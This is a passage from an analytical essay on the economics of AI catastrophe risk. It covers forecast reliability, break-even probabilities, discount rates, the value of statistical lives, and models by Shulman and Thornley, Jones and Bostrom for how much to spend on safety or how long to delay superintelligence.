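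The Forecasting Research Institute's full report confirms the figures, but it also shows that the follow-up changed more than the format. Respondents first saw ten examples of probabilities, including the chance of being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn will become US president (1 in 10 million). Percentages may have drawn people towards numbers between 1 and 99, but the examples may also have drawn them towards millions, and the survey cannot separate the two effects. One of the institute's employees, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, said the size of the difference had surprised the team. The employee's guess, which is plausible, was that the tournament's participants had probably been less affected, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

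Other surveys of the public are no steadier. In earlier work by the research group Rethink Priorities, the median American estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15 percent, although the most common answer was about 1 percent. Using odds instead of percentages would not solve the problem. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number, and suggests giving the same risk in more than one format.

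Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism therefore holds for the public's answers. An answer that can change 600,000-fold with the form of the question is hardly an estimate. The experts' numbers are probably more reliable, but the difference between, say, 3 and 5 percent means little.

### Acting on an unreliable number

An uncertain long-range forecast of AI catastrophe can still give people a reason to act, because a decision rarely requires an exact probability. Usually we only need to know whether the probability is high enough to make acting worthwhile. Many people nevertheless conclude that such forecasts give nobody a reason to act, and *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that we ought to dismiss long-range forecasts that come with low confidence.

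The research programme described earlier, which removes 1 percent of the risk of a catastrophe fifty years away, is worth about $70 billion if the probability of the catastrophe is 0.1 percent, using the same discount rate and value per life. If the programme costs exactly that, including whatever good the money could have done elsewhere, it is worth funding at any probability above 0.1 percent.

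An expert who puts the probability at 1 percent values the programme at $700 billion, and one who puts it at 20 percent values it at $14 trillion. Despite this twentyfold disagreement, both have reason to fund the programme, because both values exceed its cost. The same is true of the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, who put the probability at 0.38 percent.

The surveyed graduates' estimates of the risk fall on both sides of the break-even probability. They should value the programme at $1.4 trillion if the risk is 2 percent and at $2.3 million if it is 1 in 30 million. At Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million, the programme is worth only $7 million, so Ng should turn it down.

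Ng's figure is only as good as the reasoning behind it, though. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. If the chance of a mistake is much larger than the probability that comes out, the result is suspect. They had in mind calculations such as those for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. In symbols:

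P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × p₁ + P(flawed) × p₂

Here p₁ is the probability if the argument is sound, and p₂ the probability if it is flawed. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that Ng's argument contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1 percent if it did. The total is then slightly over 0.1 percent, and the programme is worthwhile after all. Ng could fairly reply that the 1 percent is also a guess. The formula shows that anyone relying on the figure of one in 10 million has to be extraordinarily sure of the argument for it, but not that the risk is high.

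Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act. They favor policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. Better protection for AI companies against hackers might be an example, since preventing ordinary theft could justify the expense. For measures like that, the break-even probability is zero, so forecasts of extinction are irrelevant. One reader of their essay replied that the risk could also turn out to be high, and that policies should have to help in that case too. The reader was right, because a policy that makes sense across a range of estimates has to make sense at the high end.

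They would also like to drop the numbers from public debate, because people interpret them so differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once cited her 15 percent estimate of doom as evidence that she was an optimist. But a government that gives no probability still has to decide whether to fund the programme, and if it declines, it is acting as though the risk were too small to justify the cost. Hickman's reply to the essay, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), argues that probabilities for rare and distant events can be useful for policy. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) offers some evidence for this from foreign affairs, finding that numerical estimates could make discussion more informative than words alone. It studied ordinary geopolitical questions, so it supports using numbers in general more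 than it supports any particular number for extinction.

### When the number has to be better

The two experts' disagreement did not affect whether to fund research, but it can decide whether to support a more expensive measure. Suppose that a long worldwide halt to AI development would remove 10 percent of the same risk at a cost of $35 trillion. The halt would break even if that risk were 5 percent, so the expert who says 20 percent should support it and the expert who says 1 percent should oppose it. The tournament's median specialist, at 3 percent, would also oppose the halt, while the quarter of specialists who said 12 percent or more would support it. Neither side could show the other to be wrong, which is the situation that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

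Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that even modestly better forecasts, covering only the next one to five years, would save a massive number of lives in expectation. Many people now expect advanced AI within about that time, so forecasters may not need to see decades ahead to be useful.

Even with a better probability of catastrophe, we would need a good estimate of r, the share of the risk that the action removes. If the research programme removed 0.01 percent of the risk instead of 1 percent, its break-even probability would rise from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, and the experts who say 1 and 20 percent would disagree about whether it was worthwhile too. Nobody has a track record of estimating this share. Another reader of the essay complained that a "probability of doom" does not show what any policy would change. Companies already try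 to make their systems controllable in order to sell them, the reader argued, so there is no clear baseline without safety work.

A measure meant to reduce the risk could even increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably do so. If they are right, an expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent should oppose restrictions more strongly than one who puts it at 1 percent. When a measure might do harm, people need good evidence about whether it would raise or lower the risk before they can use the size of the risk to decide whether to support it.

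Very small probabilities raise a different problem. Some people count the loss of everyone who might ever live as part of the harm of extinction, which can make the harm almost limitless, so that even a tiny chance of it seems worth acting on. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational, because the reward would be infinite. Suppose someone claims that 100 billion billion future lives are at stake, and that a $1,000 donation has a one in a trillion chance of saving them all. The expected benefit would be 100 million lives. Nobody could disprove that probability, but someone else could just as easily claim that the donation has the same chance of causing extinction.

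Caution alone does not help with such cases. According to Morris, some advocates of the precautionary principle propose treating a 0.000001 percent risk as a 0.001 percent risk if forecasters cannot reliably tell the two apart. That would multiply every invented risk in that range by 1,000, including the risks of the precautions.

The case for the research programme does not depend on this kind of arithmetic, because it includes only the deaths of 8 billion people and the programme is worth its cost at a risk of 1 in 1,000. That is below the median estimates of both groups in the tournament. Someone who doubts those estimates can ask what evidence would push the risk below 1 in 1,000 and whether the programme would remove 1 percent of it, whereas the one-in-a-trillion figure gives them nothing to examine.

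## Does a harm count for less because it comes later?

With a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe in fifty years, the research programme in the last section was worth about $70 billion at a discount rate of 5 percent a year. At a discount rate of 1 percent, it would have been worth $490 billion, so the choice of rate alone can change the estimate sevenfold.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually build a discount rate from a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who published a theory of saving in 1928:

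discount rate = pure time preference + (how fast extra consumption loses value × growth in consumption)

r = δ + ηg

Pure time preference, δ, gives later welfare less weight only because it is later. The second part of the discount rate gives later money less weight because later people will probably be richer than we are, and people get less benefit from an extra pound when they are already rich. The number η measures how quickly that benefit falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

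To derive the rule, suppose consumption grows at a rate g a year. People in t years will then consume (1 + g)^t times as much as people do now, and an extra pound will do them 1/(1 + g)^(ηt) as much good. Anyone who also has a pure time preference multiplies this by 1/(1 + δ)^t. For small rates the product is very close to 1/(1 + r)^t, where r = δ + ηg.

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom 2026), a report for the UK Treasury, recommends a δ of 0.5 percent, an η of 1.25 and a g of 1.5 percent. After a century of 1.5 percent growth, people would be 4.4 times as rich, and an extra pound would do them about 16 percent as much good as it does people today. Pure time preference lowers the pound's weight further, to about 9 percent, so most of the discount comes from growth.

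Many economists add to the discount rate the yearly chance, h, that the world ends for some other reason. If a comet kills everyone in 2080, preventing an AI catastrophe in 2100 will have helped nobody. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change set this chance at 0.1 percent a year, which gives humanity a 90 percent chance of lasting a century. Since h is a forecast, even someone who thinks all generations matter equally should include it. But anyone deciding what to do about AI has to leave AI out of h, because otherwise a higher risk from AI would be a reason to do less about it.

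Stern's figure is, if anything, high. The median expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, including AI, or about 0.08 percent a year. The UK Treasury used to add 1 percent to its discount rate for catastrophic risk. If that were all risk of human extinction, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving the next hundred years. Freeman and Groom conclude in the technical annexes to their review that the Treasury's figure overstated the risk of total collapse.

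### Money and lives

The growth part of the Ramsey rule gives no reason to care less about a later death, because being rich makes an extra pound less useful but doesn't make dying any less bad. In *Discounting the Future* (1994), the philosopher John Broome accepted that economists could discount goods but denied that this gave them any reason to discount people's wellbeing. Health economists face the same difficulty. As Hayden Holmes remarks in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, people can't trade, save or bank health as they can money.

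The UK Treasury discounted health at 1.5 percent when its standard rate was 3.5 percent, leaving out the 2 percentage points that account for economic growth. Freeman and Groom want a single rate for everything, but they would first convert health into money, using a value that rises as people grow richer. The two methods give almost the same answer. Suppose preventing a death is worth $10 million today and this value rises by 2 percent a year. In fifty years it will be $27 million, which is worth about $4.8 million now when discounted at 3.5 percent. Discounting a fixed $10 million at 1.5 percent over the same period also gives about $4.8 million.

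It is a mistake to hold the value of a life fixed and then apply the full discount rate, which gives only $1.8 million. The $70 billion estimate for the research programme contains this mistake if any of its 5 percent discount rate accounts for economic growth.

Future spending on prevention should be discounted more heavily than future deaths, because people will be richer and will miss a given sum less. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year for thirty years and at the end prevents 3,000 deaths, each valued at $10 million. Discounted at 3 percent a year, the costs are worth $19.6 billion today. If we discount the deaths only for a 0.1 percent annual chance that the world ends first, preventing them is worth $29 billion today, which is more than the programme costs. If we discount them at 3 percent as well, preventing them is worth only $12 billion, which is less than it costs.

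Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin pointed out in 1983 that if we discount costs at a higher rate than benefits, every programme looks better when we put it off for another year, so none ever starts. But this assumes that a later start saves just as many lives, whereas a safety programme that starts after the point of no return saves none.

### Should later welfare count for less?

Without growth, pure time preference and the chance of some other disaster are all that is left to discount a death. Pure time preference is the controversial part. (Whether people who may never be born count at all is a separate question.)

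Many philosophers think the discount rate on later wellbeing should be zero. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that, from an impartial point of view, the date at which someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", although he also worked out what would follow if people did it. *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (Parfit 1981) rejected the practice too. In one of Derek Parfit's examples, a person leaves broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later. The injury is as bad as it would have been the next day. With the economist Tyler Cowen, Parfit later imagined a young person dying of cancer because Cleopatra had wanted a second helping of dessert. At any constant positive discount rate, the dessert matters more than the death if the gap between them is long enough.

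Parfit also thought that discount rates obscure better reasons for caring less about distant effects. Later effects are often less certain, and later people may be better off. But neither reason applies in every case, so it is more accurate to account for uncertainty and wealth directly. Stern's review took much the same approach and discounted welfare only for the chance of extinction. In 2026, CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, recommended a zero rate of pure time preference to the Treasury.

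If we discount future welfare at 5 percent a year, one death next year counts more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Defenders of pure time preference can fairly reply that hardly anyone proposes such a high rate for welfare. At the Treasury's rate of 0.5 percent, one death next year counts as much as about 12 deaths in 500 years, which is far less absurd but still needs a justification.

In a 2007 reply to Stern, the economist William Nordhaus argued that a discount rate should match the returns people actually require when they save and invest. If capital earns 5.5 percent a year, $1 becomes about $211 in a century, whereas a climate project that returns 1.4 percent turns it into about $4, so later people would be better off with the capital.

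This is a good objection to choosing projects with poor returns, but a weak argument for discounting deaths. Someone has to keep the money invested for the whole century, and even then a larger fund can't help people who are already dead. Market returns also don't determine δ. With 2 percent growth, a return of 5.5 percent fits a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2, which were roughly Nordhaus's figures. It fits equally well with a δ of zero and an η of 2.75, which would give a later death its full weight. And people's impatience about their own pleasures doesn't show that they may ignore harm to others.

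Greaves, in *Ethics, climate change and the role of discounting*, traces the differences between climate economists' discount rates to the numbers they put into the Ramsey rule. Stern's numbers gave a rate of about 1.4 percent and Nordhaus's about 5.5 percent. After a hundred years, a financial loss keeps 25 percent of its weight at the first rate and 0.5 percent at the second, a fiftyfold difference. Most of that difference comes from the rule's growth term. Without it, a death keeps 90 percent of its weight under Stern's numbers and 23 percent under Nordhaus's, a fourfold difference.

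Kenneth Arrow, another economist, objected in 1999 that treating all generations alike would require enormous sacrifices. If an investment pays a small return forever, the gains to an endless line of later people outweigh almost any loss to those who pay for it. In a simple model where output is proportional to capital and capital earns a return R, the best share of income to save is:

share saved = (1 − δ/R) / η

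With no pure time preference and an η of 1.25, everyone should save 80 percent of their income. Few people would accept that as a duty. A pure time preference (δ) of 1 percent lowers the figure only to 64 percent if capital earns 5 percent. Parfit answered that if morality cannot demand such sacrifices, we should limit the sacrifice rather than discount later harm. Such a limit would excuse people from giving up most of their income, but not from preventing a mass death at little cost. Arrow's argument therefore gives little reason to reject a research programme that costs a small fraction of world income.

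Perhaps the best defence of something like pure time preference appeals to relationships. Most people think it is permissible to care more about their children than about their great-great-grandchildren. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?*, calls this "discounting for kinship" and asks whether it could justify a whole society in giving more weight to nearer generations. Parfit had objected that concern for our descendants should eventually stop falling with each generation, since it hardly matters whether a stranger is twenty or thirty generations away, and that favouring one's own family does not permit anyone to inflict grave harm on others. Mogensen answers these objections but finds other limitations, which he argues largely disappear when the decision concerns the global community as a whole, as decisions about extinction do.

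Even if Mogensen is right, partiality would not justify a discount that rises every year. A catastrophe in 2041 would kill us, our children and our friends, and our ties to them are just as close whether they would die in five years or fifteen. Partiality might make a catastrophe in 2300 count for less than one within our children's lifetimes, but probably not for almost nothing.

### Decades and centuries

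Here is how much weight a later harm keeps at three discount rates. The lowest is Stern's allowance for extinction, and the highest is close to the rates governments use for money.

| Yearly rate | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 100 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 74% | 55% | 41% | 5% | 0.014% |
| 1% | 91% | 82% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

Choosing an annual discount rate of 3 percent rather than 0.1 percent changes the weight of a catastrophe twenty years away by less than a factor of two. That is much smaller than the twentyfold disagreement about its probability between the two experts in the last section. The same choice changes the weight of a catastrophe 300 years away by a factor of more than 5,000, so it can easily matter more than that disagreement.

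The research programme is worth $800 billion before discounting. If the catastrophe would come in fifteen years, discounting reduces that to about $510 billion at 3 percent and $790 billion at 0.1 percent. If it would come in 300 years, the figures are about $110 million and $590 billion. So someone who believed, as Ng did in 2015, that the danger was hundreds of years away could dismiss it by choosing a rate of 3 percent. That wouldn't work for someone who accepts Ord's median date of 2038, because a death that year keeps 70 percent of its weight at 3 percent and 56 percent even at 5 percent.

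### When nobody knows the right rate

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason to discount the distant future less. Suppose 0.1 percent and 3 percent are equally likely to be right. Because we care about the weight of the harm, we should average the weights that the two rates give it, rather than the rates themselves.

Discounting at 0.1 percent and 3 percent a year gives a harm in 300 years 74 percent and 0.014 percent of its weight, for an average of 37 percent. A steady rate of 0.33 percent would give the same result. The equivalent rate is 0.74 percent over 100 years and 1.4 percent over ten. It falls over longer periods because the 3 percent case soon contributes almost nothing to the average, which then depends almost entirely on the low rate. Discounting at the average of the two rates, 1.55 percent, would give a harm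 in 300 years only 1 percent of its weight.

Weitzman's argument holds only if the uncertainty about the rate lasts. If the rate varied randomly from year to year, the high and low years would mostly cancel out and the equivalent rate would not fall. Long-run economic growth is uncertain in the lasting way, since nobody knows whether the next century will be rich or stagnant. The economist Christian Gollier noticed that if we instead average the amounts an investment might be worth in the future, the equivalent rate rises over time rather than falls. Gollier and Weitzman later agreed that the rate should fall towards its lowest possible value once the calculation properly accounts for risk and for how much people in the future will value the money.

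It is less clear that the argument works for moral uncertainty. Someone unsure whether pure time preference should be zero or 3 percent could average the weights in the same way, and would give a death in 300 years about half its full weight. But not everyone thinks we should average moral theories as if they were forecasts of interest rates. A person who does not average them has to choose between giving that death its full weight and giving it almost none.

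### The rates governments use

The UK Treasury had discounted at 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent after that, and counted nothing beyond 125 years (HM Treasury). In the autumn 2026 Budget, the government cut the main rate to 3 percent. It accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in Freeman and Groom's review in full and another five in part (University of York, 2026).

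Freeman and Groom started with the Ramsey rule and subtracted half a percentage point because a rare disaster might leave later people poorer, which makes saving for them more valuable. This gave a discount rate of 1.875 percent. They compared it with bond yields, practice in other countries and a survey, and settled on 2 percent. They then added 1 percentage point because most public projects pay off most when the economy is doing well and people need the money least.

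Protection against disasters benefits people when they need it most, so Freeman and Groom recommended a lower discount rate for projects such as preparing for pandemics. The rate starts at 1.5 percent and falls to 0.75 percent after 75 years.

The US has returned to higher discount rates. Its 2003 guidance on regulation, Circular A-4, told agencies to use 3 percent, based on how people trade present for future consumption, and 7 percent, based on the return to private capital. The Biden administration replaced both with a single rate of 2 percent in 2023. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that President Trump then ordered a return to the old guidance, and *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* dates the reversal to February 2025. But the 2003 guidance lets agencies test a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations.

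| Official rate for money | Weight after 30 years | Weight after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| UK before the 2026 change | 36% | 5% |
| UK review, standard projects | 41% | 8% |
| UK review, disaster protection | 64% | 34% |
| US now, 3% | 41% | 5% |
| US now, 7% | 13% | 0.1% |
| US, 2023 to February 2025, 2% | 55% | 14% |

Experts agree more than these changes suggest. *Discounting Disentangled*, a survey of over 200 experts, found that more than three-quarters would accept a discount rate of 2 percent, although most did not get their own figure from the simple Ramsey rule. A US agency that used 7 percent would be well outside the range most experts accept. It would also badly undercount later deaths if it did not raise the value of a life as incomes grew.

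AI safety work could qualify for the UK's proposed disaster rate if it prevented a crisis that left survivors much poorer, because each pound saved would be worth more to them. The argument does not extend to extinction, which would leave no survivors. Freeman and Groom advise the Treasury not to rely too heavily on standard rates for its largest projects, and to analyse welfare effects directly for anything more than 125 years away. Extinction also needs direct analysis, however soon it might come, because the Ramsey rule is designed to value small changes in a growing economy and extinction would end the economy.

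## What do people alive today stand to gain or lose?

The simplest way to assess extinction is to count the people it would kill. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for particular people, and many who hold such a view count only people who already exist. The later extinction happens, the fewer of those people it would kill, because more of them will already have died of other causes.

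### Who will still be alive

About 8.3 billion people are alive today, and about 80 percent of them will still be alive around 2050. Population Clock's *What will the world population be in 2100?*, which takes its figures from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, projects a population of about 9.64 billion by then. With about 130 million births a year until then, some 3 billion of those people will have been born after today, which leaves about 6.6 billion who are already alive.

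Pew Research Center projects that 2.4 billion people will be 65 or over in 2100. Everyone alive today will be at least 73 by then, so at most 29 percent of us can still be alive. The true share must be lower, because the 2.4 billion includes roughly a billion people in their late sixties and early seventies who have not been born yet. That leaves 1.4 billion survivors, or 17 percent of today's population.

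The table below gives similar rough estimates for other years. The last column shows what share of the total remaining life expectancy of people alive today falls after each date.

| Year | People now living who are still alive | Share of their remaining years still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 2038 | 91% | 75% |
| 2050 | 80% | 55% |
| 2075 | 50% | 20% |
| 2100 | 17% | 3% |

Extinction in 2100 would kill more than a billion people alive today, but they would be old, and today's population would lose only about 3 percent of its remaining years of life. If extinction came in 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI, it would lose three-quarters. The LEAP experts' answers imply a 50 percent chance of AGI by the late 2050s, when around 70 percent of people alive today will still be living. So the claim that people alive today have little at stake is false for the dates most forecasters now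 give, although it is nearly true for 2100 and was true for the dates Ng had in mind in 2015.

### The price of a small risk

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain how governments estimate the value of a statistical life. Officials find out how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying this year by a small amount, often 1 in 10,000. They can survey people, or look at what people pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wages, and European ones tend to rely on surveys.

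Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The US Department of Transportation's main 2021 figure for the value of preventing one death was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, and it becomes less reliable as the risk grows. Someone who pays $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk probably can't pay $1.18 million to avoid a 1 in 10 risk. At the same rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk would cost $118,000, more than most people earn in a year, though many could pay it over a decade or two.

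### A 1 percent risk in ten years

Shulman, a researcher, and Thornley, a philosopher, argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they take most of their probabilities from Ord. He estimates that over a century, the existential risk is 10 percent from AI and 3 percent from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war is 5 percent.

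If these risks are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83 percent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17 percent. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is about 1.85 percent a decade. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of under 9 billion people, so each American's risk of dying in one is at least five-ninths of 1.85 percent, or 1.03 percent. A few Americans will die of something else first, which lowers this to about 1 percent. That is roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car crash over the same decade.

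AI accounts for a little over half of this. Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI, treated in the same way, gives each American a risk of about 0.6 percent. That figure could be too high or too low. Shulman and Thornley count all of Ord's existential catastrophes as mass deaths, but in some of them humanity loses control of its future while most people survive. They also spread the risk evenly over time, though they acknowledge that this decade may be safer than later ones. Newer forecasts suggest the opposite for AI. Ord's 10 percent combined a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a century with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it came. His newer median forecast for human-level AI is 2038. If he still put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, there would be a 10 percent risk within twelve years.

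The two authors then propose a package of measures to reduce all three risks, including vaccines, protective equipment, a system for detecting new pathogens in waste water, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. The items they list would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion to be safe. They think the package would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

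A reduction of that size would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. If every cost comes at the start of the decade and every benefit at the end, discounting at 7 percent a year lowers that value to $646 billion, still well above $400 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if the analysis ignores everyone born later.

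Shulman and Thornley chose pessimistic figures. With a risk reduction of 0.5 points, a life valued at $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The margin is smaller under another common method, which values each year of healthy life at $100,000. The cautious estimate of the benefits is then about $412 billion. At the older figure of $50,000 per year, the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test unless it reduced the risk by more than 0.1 points.

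Most of the money would go toward reducing pandemic risk, and the paper argues that preventing another Covid-19 would justify that part by itself. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. On the cautious figures, $10 billion is worth spending if it removes about one part in 700 of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies for the decade. If the risk is instead based on the 0.38 percent that the median superforecaster gave in 2022, the spending would have to remove about 2 percent of this decade's share. Neither reduction is obviously unachievable, but nobody has measured how much such spending reduces the risk.

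This gives a government a reason to act, but it gives an individual acting alone much less of one. As Shulman and Thornley point out, someone who works for a safer world bears a large part of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit. Ten billion dollars is about $30 for each American. Paying that can be in everyone's interest, but only if all the others pay too.

### How much of national income?

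In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think that AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US produces per person in a year.

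But money can't simply buy the risk away, so Jones multiplies three factors:

s / (1 − s) = e × p × v

Here s is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk. The factor e is the effectiveness of spending, or the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The factor p is the risk that remains, and the factor v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

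For a quick estimate, Jones takes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent, about $1,000 a person. As a check, suppose everyone pays 1 percent more. Each person pays an extra $10, and the risk of death falls by one in a million, a reduction worth $10 at $10 million a life.

Jones's full model lets effectiveness fall as spending rises. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent and comes at the end of ten years, and half of it is removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

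| Assumption | Share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger 5 years away | 16.9% |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2% |

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from zero to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The best amount would also be zero if the baseline risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending were five times less effective.

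These percentages, from the March 2025 working paper, look much too high. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years would cost 158 percent of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The model seems to count ten years of spending as if it were one year's. If we count all ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4 percent.

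The quick estimate passes the same check, as long as the $1,000 is a total for the whole period rather than a yearly amount. For the US it comes to about $340 billion, close to the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. The full model gives such a different answer because its baseline assumes that spending does little to reduce the risk. On Jones's curve, $400 billion would reduce the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect at least twenty times that reduction from the same sum, though their package would also pay for work on pandemics and nuclear war. The case for spending therefore depends heavily on whether cheap and effective projects exist. Jones's curve doesn't allow for a few such projects at the start, and a government that found some should fund them even if spending a tenth of GDP would be foolish.

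### How the stake shrinks with distance

Jones values a 40-year-old's life at $10 million because that person has about 40 years left. If the catastrophe is ten years away, only 30 of those years are at stake, so he reduces the value to $7.5 million and then discounts it at 1 percent a year. This part of his calculation does not depend on how effective spending is.

Jones considers dangers up to 20 years away. The table below extends his method to longer horizons and other ages, so the figures are not his. It shows how much a person of each age would pay today to remove a 1 percent risk of death at each horizon. It assumes that each remaining year of life is worth $250,000, and that the ten-year-old has 70 years left and the 70-year-old has 15.

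| Years until the danger | Aged 10 | Aged 40 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $136,000 | $68,000 | $11,000 |
| 20 | $102,000 | $41,000 | nothing |
| 30 | $74,000 | $18,500 | nothing |
| 40 | $50,000 | nothing | nothing |

The zeros slightly understate the stake, because some 40-year-olds will live to 90 and could still be harmed by a danger 40 years away. US agencies also generally use one value of life for adults of every age, which would make the columns more alike. But the overall pattern is right. For someone in middle age, moving the danger from ten years away to thirty removes nearly three-quarters of the personal stake, mostly because they will already have lived many of their remaining years by then. Discounting explains only a small part of the drop.

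A child's stake in avoiding a catastrophe shrinks far less than an adult's as the danger becomes more distant. A ten-year-old has more to lose from a catastrophe in 30 years than a 40-year-old has from one in ten. Children can't pay or vote, so a policy based on what today's adults would pay for their own safety will undercount children's interests. Many adults would gladly pay for their children's safety too, which is consistent with a person-affecting view because the children already exist.

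### The case for hurrying

The same concern for the living can also support taking risks with AI, a conclusion that worries many people. In an earlier paper, from 2024, Jones asked how much risk people should accept in return for AI that made the economy grow faster. He was surprised to find that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today, although his earlier work did much to persuade people that human extinction would be terrible because of everyone who might live later. He points out that 170,000 people die every day and that, without a radical change in medicine, everyone now living will die too. He argues that, for them, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian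 roulette.

His simplest model gives people 40 more years of life on average without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of people that age die each year, and at that rate a person would live for about another 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

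(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any x below about 97 percent. This limit depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent, and if it added none, no risk would be worth taking for the sake of a longer life.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed fraction every year, while about 2.5 percent of the people waiting die annually. Waiting another year makes sense roughly as long as it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance of dying during the year. The best wait is:

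t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, k is the rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the logarithm is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the formula gives:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
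|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, people die while waiting and gain little from the delay, and if it is very fast, the work is soon finished. The second row is still alarming, because people considering only their own life expectancy would accept nearly a one in three chance of extinction even though waiting longer could reduce the risk further.

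Discounting matters more here than it did for near-term deaths, because most of the added years of life are centuries away. At a pure time preference of 3 percent a year, 1,400 more years of life are worth less than twice as much as 40. This discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model from 97 percent to 44 percent. In the timing model, with the risk falling from 50 percent by a tenth each year, it lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after superintelligence is twice as good, the best wait then falls to 6.7 years.

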